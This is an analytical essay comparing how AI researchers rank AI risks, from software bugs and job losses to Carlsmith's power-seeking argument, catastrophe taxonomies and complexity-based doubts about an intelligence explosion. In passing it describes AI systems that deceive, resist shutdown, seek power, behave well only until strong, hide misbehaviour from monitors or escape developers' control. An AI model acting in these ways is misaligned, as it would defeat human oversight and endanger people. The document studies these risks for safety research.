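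The existence of a research field can be a reason not to give it more money. When hundreds of people already work on software verification, one more may add less than the first person to work seriously on a neglected problem. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledge in the October paper that no one had done in-depth formal work on an intelligence explosion, and that gap could justify a modest shift of effort towards the subject. They leave room for this, and their ranking would be much harder to defend if they had wanted researchers to stop studying loss of control.

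Another possible reason to begin with ordinary failures is that safeguards against them would still be useful later. Dietterich and Horvitz don't make this argument explicitly, but they describe both near-term and longer-term challenges as part of fielding "robust and safe computing systems". Dietterich came closer in March 2015, when he told Stauth that engineers should build systems that stay safe even when their AI components make mistakes.

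A car could have a separate emergency brake, for example, that responds to any obstacle ahead regardless of what the driving software decides, so an engineer could keep it when a better driving program came along. Many access limits and alarms also carry over to more capable systems, as long as those systems don't find a way around them. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark raised this problem about machines that have a reason to avoid shutdown. Bundy, too, expects safeguards to need renewing. He wants AI systems' explanations and warnings to users, and the methods for verifying those systems, to keep pace as the systems improve themselves.

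### Fear and misplaced trust

Dietterich and Horvitz write that computer scientists owe the public "an open, two-way channel" about the opportunities, concerns, remedies and realities of AI. They don't connect this duty with the order of risks, but the order matters because people who picture the wrong danger may take the wrong precautions.

Bundy describes how an exaggerated idea of machine intelligence could lead to an ordinary accident. A person who sees a program beat the best human players at the board game Go may assume it is intelligent in other ways too, and might then trust a medical program with a disease it can't recognise. Bundy proposes making designers responsible for telling users about a system's limits, and giving each system a model of its own scope so that it can warn people when they use it outside that scope.

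*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report by the seventeen-member study panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". The panel also warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting mistakes would slow AI's development or drive it underground, and impede work on making it safe.

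The panel's main finding covers only life in a typical North American city up to 2030, excluding military uses, so it doesn't address a danger that might arrive in 2050 or begin with a weapons system. The panel also wasn't entirely independent, because Horvitz sat on the committee that set its task and one of its members, Ece Kamar, worked at Microsoft Research. In their overview, the members go beyond their fifteen-year horizon and make the much bigger claim that a race of superhuman robots is probably not even possible.

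Some of these computer scientists say that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from real problems. Weld calls the intelligence explosion and Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, "a dangerous distraction from real issues". Bundy thinks concern about very smart machines obscures the threat from dumb ones. Neither gives an example of safety work that lost money or staff because of talk about superintelligence.

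Alarm about superintelligence helped pay for research on ordinary failures at least once, in 2015. Musk, who had warned about summoning a demon, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety. Dietterich told Stauth that the risks of AI were getting "long-overdue attention" and that the grant would help, including with work on cyberattacks.

These writers mostly agree on which risks should not come first, but less on which should. Dietterich stressed algorithms that don't work. Dubhashi and Lappin consider job loss the "very real and substantive threat", and cite reports that automation could eliminate up to half the jobs in economies such as the United States and Sweden within a few decades. Weld's list of real issues starts with unemployment, then the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem of misread goals.

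Bundy tries to unify the October list by saying that all its threats come from AI that is "too dumb, not too smart". This explains bugs and many bad handovers, but not the effects on jobs and wages. Dietterich and Horvitz attribute those effects to "increasingly competent automation", and software that did its job badly would put far fewer people out of work.

### *AI as Normal Technology*

The fullest recent statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable with electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously. They expect AI to become far more capable. Their argument is about the gap between what AI can do and how it affects the world.

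That distance has several stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations gradually reorganise around them. Factory owners waited nearly forty years for the full benefits of electricity because they first had to redesign their factories. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than twenty years because safety limited how much they could expand each round of road tests. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use, so these slow stages give people many opportunities to catch faults and keep control.

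Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the October paper's airport car with the example of a robot asked to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. The robot takes the request so literally that it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important. The example also responds to a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous, in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. They think such a machine would have failed much easier tests long before it had any power.

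This is a good argument about faults that show up in easy tests, but one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows its limits. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which isn't available when a hospital needs the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the case to explain why cautious sectors adopt AI slowly, but hospitals adopted this tool even though they are a cautious sector.

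A system that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards would be harder still to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem and expect developers to detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. If detection fails, they rely on defences outside the model.

They divide the risks into five types, which overlap only partly with the five October classes.

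| Type in *AI as Normal Technology* | Nearest October class | Where Narayanan and Kapoor look for protection |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Bugs and shared autonomy | Companies that build and use AI, with regulation where market incentives fall short |
| Arms races that lead to accidents | None | Safety rules for each industry |
| Misuse | None | Defences at the target, such as email filters |
| Misalignment: acting against the intent of developer or user | Sorcerer's Apprentice | Trials in less important jobs, and the same outside defences as for misuse |
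| Systemic harms, such as inequality and mass surveillance | Socioeconomic effects | Stronger institutions and less concentrated power |

Narayanan and Kapoor differ most from Dietterich and Horvitz in how they would make AI safe. In 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz wanted machines that work out what people mean. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this can stop misuse, because the same request can be innocent or criminal. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't distinguish marketing from phishing. Giving it a lot of information about the user would help, but anyone who broke into the system could then steal that information. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather give a system as little access as it needs, log and monitor its actions, make those actions reversible, and protect the people and computers that an attacker might target.

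They also rank the ordinary risks differently. If AI is a normal technology, they write, systemic harms are "far more important than the catastrophic ones". They think competition and regulation can deal with many accidents. They note that among American self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm than that a car did. Their ranking therefore puts first the problems that Dietterich and Horvitz left for longer study with economists and others, and the software failures that led the October list look comparatively manageable.

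Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk on their list. They call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the question. Because astronomers responded to the uncertainty by taking more measurements, the comparison is a better reason to study misalignment closely than to give it a low priority. Dietterich and Horvitz recommended a similar approach to loss of control.

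Narayanan and Kapoor are more consistent about probabilities than Dubhashi and Lappin. They think nobody has a sound basis for estimating AI risk, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore reject arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss and let the result outweigh everything else. This helps defend the reliability-first view against one objection, but it also means they can't rely on the October paper's claim that the risk is "very small".

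They had recommended resilience, which means preparing to limit and absorb harm that no one can fully predict, mainly as a response to possible catastrophes. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said they should have been clearer about its importance for more diffuse harms as well. For example, people's attachment to AI companions had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. Anyone listing near-term risks should therefore be cautious, because those can be hard to foresee too.

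They also explained why they had written so little about AI that improves itself. They argued that even if it happened, a system's power would be limited mainly by what people and institutions allow, so a better design wouldn't remove those limits. They didn't think it would be "particularly hard" to keep control of AI without first giving it the right goals.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project dispute six of the essay's theses, including that outside control is enough and that people can set speculative risks aside. Development and use are also less separate than the essay suggests. A company that tests a new system on a network, or has it write the company's own software, has given it some access before any customer buys it.

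The choice of priorities has higher stakes in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute than it had in 2015. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted more spending on software verification, which would have done little harm even if they were wrong about superintelligence. Some of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor favour could do a lot of harm if their own view of superintelligence is wrong. They support the open release of AI models, partly to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

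## How lists built around catastrophe divide the risk

Advice to change course if a policy goes wrong is useful only if people can still do so. Those who hold the catastrophe-first view begin with outcomes that would make changing course impossible. Some divide the risk into a chain of steps, and others into kinds of catastrophe.

### Why start with the worst outcome

Engineers have made most technologies safer by learning from failures. After the China Airlines flight 006 accident, investigators were able to use the flight recorder to work out what the captain had missed. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that nobody could learn this way from an existential catastrophe, which they define as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential, so researchers would have to prevent one without ever having seen one. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in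 the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call this an "evidence dilemma", because work on safeguards has to begin before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities that would make them necessary.

A good record in ordinary use is only weak evidence that an AI system is safe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people. Researchers found a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently, although it still had a large advantage over anyone who didn't know about the flaw.

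The best reason for treating loss of control separately is that a capable system with the wrong objective might work against the people trying to stop it. Engineers who repair an ordinary fault can usually expect it to stay the same while they study it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) draws a similar contrast with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

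The drawback of starting here is that there are no past cases to count. Writers therefore break the catastrophe into parts that they can think about one at a time, and the arithmetic depends on the kind of part. If several steps must all happen, the probability of the catastrophe is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

where each p is the probability of a step given the steps before it. If there are several independent kinds of catastrophe, the probability of at least one is

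P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Adding a required step to a chain of events can only lower the estimated total risk, while adding another kind of catastrophe to a list can only raise it. Four independent kinds with a 5% chance each give about an 18.5% chance of at least one. Someone who thinks in chains may therefore end up less worried than someone who thinks in lists, even if they agree about the facts.

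### Bostrom's argument

The best-known chain is the one in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In outline, it has six steps:

1. Machines can become far more intelligent than people. Computers already have large physical advantages. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run at about two billion cycles a second.
2. The rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence could be fast. The first system to get there might then be so far ahead that nobody could stop it from dominating the world.
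3. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that a machine's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its goal could be.
4. Very different goals give a system similar reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources, because all of these help it to achieve the goal. This is the "instrumental convergence thesis".
5. People would find it very hard to specify a goal that is safe for such a system to pursue without limit. Tests might not reveal a bad one, because a system that is still weak has a reason to cooperate until it is strong enough not to.
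6. The first superintelligence could therefore take control and use the world's resources for something that people don't value, leaving humanity extinct or powerless.

The third step surprises many readers, who expect a very intelligent machine to realise that its goal is silly. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at losing, and it never has to conclude that it ought to win instead. But he also notes that the thesis is only about what is possible in principle, so the systems people actually build could still tend towards certain goals.

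The October paper's argument from computational complexity targets the second step. Without a fast rise, several systems might develop side by side, and people would have more time to correct mistakes. Bostrom's version would be much weaker, but some of the other steps would be unaffected, because a machine that improved slowly could still have a bad goal and a reason to avoid being switched off.

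### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his version in April 2021 at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. He relies less than Bostrom does on very rapid improvement or a single dominant machine. He points out that chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans even though no one person or institution rules the world. Many AI systems could disempower people in the same way while competing with one another.

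Carlsmith's premises are about systems with three properties. Such systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. They also understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they would gain by having power over people and the world. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He gives each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true.

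| By 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
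| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false because collections of specialised programs might do most of the work that people want done. The third premise is easy to misread because it is a comparison. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will meet, and he thinks that testing, liability and fear of a public backlash would keep many bad systems out of use.

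The fourth premise sets its threshold at $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first and some people to respond to them, but he is pessimistic about international cooperation and thinks less careful developers would put pressure on the rest. Even a $1 trillion disaster falls far short of what the fifth premise requires. People sometimes give up useful technologies, and they might do so with AI. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and governments and scientists have largely avoided human cloning.

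The six figures multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't include six new figures, so readers can't tell which of his judgements had changed. Raising only the third and fifth premises, from 40% to 56% each, would have been enough to take the total from 5% to 10%.

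### What a chain reveals

The main advantage of a chain of premises is that two people who disagree about the conclusion can find which premises they disagree about. Dietterich and Horvitz call the risk of losing control "very small and far in the future" without giving a number. Someone who takes "very small" to mean one in a thousand by 2070, but accepts Carlsmith's first three figures, must think there is only about one chance in 200 that the last three premises all hold if the first three do. This is a strong claim about how well people would respond to dangerous systems already on the market, and readers couldn't infer it from the words "very small" alone.

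A chain of premises also makes it easier to see which premise an objection applies to. Carlsmith's premises don't include an intelligence explosion. If the October paper's doubts about one are right, powerful systems could take longer to build, which would lower the probability of the first premise, and people could have more time to react, which would lower the probability of the fifth. Neither probability would fall close to zero. Horvitz's expectation that people will be "very proactive" applies to the later premises. If the research he and Dietterich proposed on machines that understand human intentions succeeded, it would lower the probability of the third.

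People could also intervene at any step. Research that halved the probability of the third premise would halve the total, and so would a treaty that halved the probability of the fifth. Researchers can also look for evidence on one step without settling the rest. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, including that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use.

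### How a chain can mislead

Multiplying probabilities can give a result that looks more exact than it is. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for his premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

There is also a more systematic problem. Each figure has to be the probability of a premise in a world where the earlier premises have come true, and people find it hard to imagine such a world fully. Suppose there are three steps, and that nobody knows whether controlling AI is hard or easy. The two possibilities are equally likely. If control is hard, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers the steps separately will give each of them 50%, and multiply to get 12.5%. The correct answer is

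½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

which is almost three times as high. If the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the second step becomes 82% likely. If both happen, the third becomes 89% likely. In Carlsmith's argument, widespread damage from power-seeking systems would likewise be evidence that people are bad at controlling them. He says that he has tried to allow for this, but nobody can check how well he succeeded.

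The number of steps can also affect the answer. A cautious forecaster may not want to give any claim about the future more than 90%. Ten such claims multiply to 35%, and twenty to 12%, so a critic can make almost any prediction look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. Very short chains can make a prediction look too likely, because a single premise can hide several things that all have to go wrong.

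A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's total leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power, and those in which a system does terrible damage without seeking power. A low total therefore wouldn't show that the overall risk from AI was low.

Two of his other doubts point towards a lower figure. He thinks his story is "a very specific way things could go", and predictions of that sort are usually wrong. He also discusses AI mostly with people who already worry about it. His 5% is best treated as a clear record of one careful person's opinion.

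### Lists of kinds of catastrophe

A list covers more routes to catastrophe, but its writer has to choose how to sort them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveyed many such lists and found the choice of categories "fairly subjective". The differences between lists are easier to understand when we know what each writer wanted to use the list for.

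Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms by who is accountable and what they intended. The Russell here is Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote the research priorities document. They borrow a method from safety engineering, the fault tree, in which engineers begin with the event they want to prevent and divide its possible causes until every case has a place. Critch and Russell start with harm to society from AI and ask up to five questions about the people who created it:

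- Is one group mainly accountable for the technology? If not, the type is *diffusion of responsibility*.
- Did the group expect a major effect on society? If not, the harm was *bigger than expected*.
- Did it expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm was *worse than expected*.
- Did it intend harm? If not, this is *willful indifference*.
- Was it acting for a state? If so, this is *state weaponization*, and otherwise *criminal weaponization*.

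Critch and Russell's questions put every risk in a category, but they admit that this alone is of little use, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month was a prime number would do the same. Their questions are useful because the answers suggest who could have acted differently. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market. No single company was responsible, so asking one of them to test its program more carefully would not have helped.

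Hendrycks and colleagues divide the risk by the cause of the catastrophe. Their four categories are malicious use, in which someone intends the harm; an AI race, in which competition pushes people to take risks; organisational risks, which lead to accidents; and rogue AIs, where the harm comes from the system itself. They acknowledge that some of their scenarios are mutually incompatible, and they include scenarios they think unlikely because they want to find out what could go wrong.

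Shah and colleagues sort risks by which defences would work against them. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately causes against the developer's wishes. In cases of misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. A mistake is harm that the system causes without realising it, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions between many people, organisations or systems, where changing any single one of them wouldn't have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues stress that a real case can belong to several groups, for example if a misaligned system got a criminal to help it escape from its developer's computers.

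The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Chin records the same three in an earlier overview of advanced AI. "Malfunctions" covers both unreliable software and loss of control, so the heading is easy to remember but doesn't help much in choosing a defence.

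### Where the five classes fit

None of these writers set out to match the October paper, so some of the placements in this table are judgement calls.

| October class | Critch and Russell | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | Worse than expected | Organisational risks | Mistakes | Malfunctions |
| Cyberattacks | Criminal or state weaponization | Malicious use; organisational risks for theft of a system | Misuse, although the attacker may not be a user | Malicious use |
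| Sorcerer's Apprentice | Worse than expected | Rogue AIs | Misalignment if the system knows, a mistake if it doesn't | Malfunctions |
| Shared autonomy | Worse than expected | Organisational risks | No clear place | Malfunctions or systemic risks |
| Socioeconomic effects | Diffusion of responsibility or willful indifference | AI race | Structural risks | Systemic risks |

In their October list, Dietterich and Horvitz put bugs next to misread objectives, which they called the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, and treated both as technical problems that current research was addressing. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment, and the Sorcerer's Apprentice class includes both. If a car drives to the airport at 125 mph because it can't predict that its passenger would object, it has made a mistake. It is misaligned if it can predict that its passenger and its developer would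 both object, but speeds anyway because its training rewarded short journeys.

The two cars need different remedies. The mistaken car would benefit from knowing more about people, and Shah and colleagues include better capabilities among their four main remedies for mistakes. The other three are keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, having a separate safeguard check its actions, and introducing it in stages. The misaligned car already knows enough, and making it more capable might only make it better at hiding its speed from the developer. Shah and colleagues also expect supervision to get harder as a system's abilities move further beyond those of its supervisors. The October paper's advice that a machine should stop and "ask for directions" works for a car that is unsure, but not for the misaligned car, because it isn't unsure.

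The line between misalignment and mistakes is harder to draw in practice. Shah and colleagues use "knowing" in a very broad sense that includes an "instinctive" bias picked up in training and cases where training has taught a system to believe that a harmful action is good. As a result, many failures that look like mistakes count as misalignment. Developers also can't always tell from the outside what a system knew.

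The same event can be both a bug and a misread objective. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers, while training a system to write helpful, uplifting text, accidentally reversed the sign of the reward during a code cleanup. The system was then rewarded for what they had meant to penalise, and overnight it began producing hateful and sexually explicit text. The error was an ordinary coding mistake, but it gave the system the wrong objective. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the event as an organisational accident, while someone who looked only at the system's behaviour might have called the system misaligned.

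### What the October list lacks

All four catastrophe lists have a heading for deliberate misuse, but the October paper does not. Hendrycks and colleagues show how little effort misuse can take. In 2022, researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it preferred toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

The October paper also doesn't cover races between developers. Suppose two companies would both prefer to spend six months testing their next systems. Each fears losing customers if it tests while the other doesn't, so neither does. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same pressure on armies, which may hand decisions to machines because their rivals' machines react faster than people can. Dietterich and Horvitz ask researchers, industry and government to put more effort into safety, but a company in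 a race may want to do that and still feel unable to accept the delay.

The third gap is the omission of systems that seek power or deceive people. This matters for monitors, the safeguard Dietterich and Horvitz prefer in the October paper. Shah and colleagues also want monitors, but they borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. They warn against using the monitor's verdicts to train the system, because it might learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Dietterich and Horvitz didn't need that warning because the systems they describe aren't trying to get past the monitor.

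Chin distinguishes incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. This explains much of the difference between the lists. Bugs and bad handovers come from incompetence, while misuse, deception and power-seeking come from competence and get more dangerous as AI improves. The distinction doesn't separate the lists completely, though, because the 2015 lists include job losses from automation, which also come from competence.

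Reducing the risk in one category can also increase it in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a terrorist than one that often gets the request wrong. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and recommend good governance and outside controls on AI systems in any case. Their point also applies to the October paper, because the machines Dietterich and Horvitz want, which grasp what people intend, would be more useful to people who intend harm. Their test of whether most people would find a request "reasonable" would stop some of that harm, provided the user couldn't disguise the request.

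*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a list of possible catastrophes to argue against the idea that the first country to build and align a very powerful AI system would have won. Several of the catastrophes could still happen. Whoever controlled the system might use it to dominate the world, and other countries might start a war to prevent that. Carlsmith left such outcomes out of his chain, so it can't be used to make this argument.

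### What the catastrophe lists lose

Some of these lists leave out routine bugs almost entirely. Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes from their paper because testing and other standard practices already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect the same for AI. They add that this is partly because they count harm as severe only if an incident significantly harms humanity. Knight Capital's loss of $440 million is less than a two-thousandth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Leaving out a failure of that size is reasonable in a paper about catastrophe, and Shah and colleagues say that other risks matter too. But a reader who used their paper as a guide to AI safety in general would learn little about the failures a hospital or a trading firm is most likely to have.

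Hendrycks and colleagues give accidents more space. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems inevitably have accidents because nobody can foresee all the ways their parts will interact. The aim should then be to stop small accidents from turning into disasters. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a yellow maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a critical valve was closed. An example like this would fit the October paper as well as it fits a study of catastrophe.

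Of the risks on the 2015 lists, the handover of control is the one the four schemes cover worst. None of them gives it a heading of its own, and it fits Shah and colleagues' scheme especially badly. The trouble on flight 006 came from how the captain and the autopilot shared the task. Nobody misused the autopilot, which worked roughly as designed and had no aim of its own.

This matters for catastrophes because the proposed safeguards often depend on a person stepping in. Hendrycks and colleagues want people to stay involved in key decisions, and say that only a human should decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The captain of flight 006 was in charge but poorly prepared to step in, and an officer with a few minutes to judge a machine's warning of incoming missiles could be just as poorly prepared. The October paper's fourth class is about whether such a person can do the job, and writers who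 focus on catastrophe and rely on human oversight need to answer that question.

### Small harms that add up

The contrast between everyday failures and catastrophes may be too sharp. Chin cites work that distinguishes decisive risks, in which one event does the damage, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms build up. Critch and Russell count harms to individuals as harms to society once they are widespread enough. They compare AI with lead in food. No single meal contains enough to notice, but over the years the lead can damage the mental health of a whole population, and then the institutions that depend on it.

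The comparison with lead is a good argument that undramatic failures can be catastrophic too, but it is less clear that AI's small harms would build up in the same way. Small harms have to reinforce one another or become irreversible to cause a catastrophe. Lead stays in the body, whereas a company can correct a wrong credit decision, and a thousand separate car crashes don't make the next one worse.

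Critch and Russell offer stories in which this happens. In one, employers use a program to predict which applicants are likely to be arrested. The people they reject can't find work, and some steal to get by. Police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, so the arrests seem to confirm its predictions, and employers reject more people like those arrested.

In a longer story, companies automate their management and then most of their work, because those that don't can't compete. The automated companies trade increasingly with each other and form a "production web" that can run without people. By the time it is using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on it too heavily to switch it off easily. All this happens without a serious bug at any company or a takeover by any single system.

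These stories are invented. Critch and Russell's real example, the flash crash, shows that programs from different companies can do great damage together, but people were able to reverse the damage. The fossil fuel industry is a better precedent for the production web. People built it and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies have interfered with regulators. Lead also supports a more hopeful view, since governments eventually brought in rules and tests for food.

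Of the October paper's classes, the last, socioeconomic effects, has the strongest case for being an accumulative risk. Grey and Segerie list mass unemployment as accumulative, along with the concentration of power and people's loss of skills they no longer use. Whether these are catastrophes depends partly on the definition. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population and recovery is still possible, while Chin requires several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. Widespread job losses could affect a tenth of humanity without killing millions, so if governments coped reasonably well, the losses might meet Grey and Segerie's definition but not Chin's.

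## Whether runaway self-improvement is improbable

Harms that build up slowly give people time to respond, but an intelligence explosion might not, so its likelihood matters when deciding which risks to study first. Dietterich and Horvitz thought an explosion unlikely, as the 2009 AAAI panel had. In their Communications of the ACM article, they write that such a process "runs counter to our current understandings" of how computational complexity limits learning and reasoning. They add that self-design might still lead to "significant jumps in competencies". This concession is important because one large jump could cause trouble even if no others followed.

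### The argument from complexity

Computational complexity theory describes how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose a computer looks for the best plan by checking every combination of n yes-or-no choices. There are 2^n combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work.

| Choices | Combinations | Time at a billion combinations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
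| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2 quintillion | 37 years |
| 70 | 1.2 sextillion | 37,000 years |

Each added choice doubles the work, and 2^10 is 1,024, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more choices in the same time, or 70 instead of 60. A computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more.

If machines designed better machines, and each generation searched a thousand times faster than the last, the largest problem a machine could solve in 37 years would grow from 60 choices to 70, then 80. Exponential growth in speed would produce only linear growth in the size of the problems machines could solve.

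Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, likewise argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity". He adds that no amount of extra power would help with undecidable problems, which no program can solve in every case. He still expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to "painfully" program much of that ability themselves.

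The technology writer Ramez Naam tried out the milder assumption that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. Suppose a team with an intelligence of 1 can build a machine with an intelligence of 2. In the same time, that machine can build one of about 2.8, which can build one of about 3.4. The gains keep shrinking, and the sequence never gets past 4. The online essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* discusses Naam's posts at length.

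### Where the argument falls short

Results about computational complexity often concern the worst case, meaning the time a method would need to find the exact best answer to every possible version of a problem. People rarely need a method that can do this. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 61 quadrillion trips, so checking them all is impractical for any large number of cities. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that researchers have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

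Walsh anticipated this objection. He grants that AI mostly relies on heuristics, shortcuts that usually work, but replies that heuristics also have limits and that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some problems. That is true, but he gives no reason to think that designing a better AI system is one of them.

People face the same limits as machines, and a machine only has to do better than people to cause trouble. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly. They would "merely need to be smarter than us", with better imperfect shortcuts than the ones people evolved. Chess and Go are both hard in the complexity theorist's sense, and machines beat the best human players without playing perfectly.

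Naam's sequence also depends on every generation having the same amount of computing. If each machine has twice as much as its designer, the same rule gives intelligences of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Whether the process dies out therefore depends on how much computing each generation gets as well as on how hard the problem is.

So complexity theory makes it implausible that any machine could become intelligent without limit, but it doesn't show how far above people the limit is. Walsh himself says there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to that limit, though also little reason to assume it is far away. The argument still has supporters, such as Adams (2026), who in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* considers complexity a sturdier basis than vague ideas of intelligence for thinking about what AI can do. He has a point about the vagueness, but a theorem about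 worst cases doesn't show how hard AI research is in practice, so that still has to be investigated.

Such general considerations also lead different people to different conclusions. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) notes that he had published arguments similar to Walsh's a year before Walsh did, but had leaned towards expecting an intelligence explosion. Dietterich and Horvitz could reasonably doubt that one would happen, but their argument had too many gaps to justify the phrase "runs counter to".

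### Dietterich's four steps

Dietterich (2015) had already given a more careful account in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, a short essay for the website Edge. He argues that an intelligence explosion can't happen by accident, because it would need a very specific kind of system that repeats four steps.

First, the system would have to run experiments. Pure reasoning can advance mathematics and parts of physics, but most scientific knowledge comes from testing hypotheses against the world. Dietterich thought this step was clearly feasible because "automated scientists" already existed.

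In the second step, the experiments would have to reveal simplifying structure, which lets people get around complexity. Suppose the 60 choices in the table fall into six groups of ten, and choices in different groups don't affect each other. A computer can then solve each group separately, checking 6 × 1,024 combinations, or about 6,000, instead of more than a quintillion. An intelligence explosion would require repeated discoveries of this kind. Dietterich writes that few computer scientists or electrical engineers would claim that their research had reached its limits, though one might hope that people had already found all the useful shortcuts.

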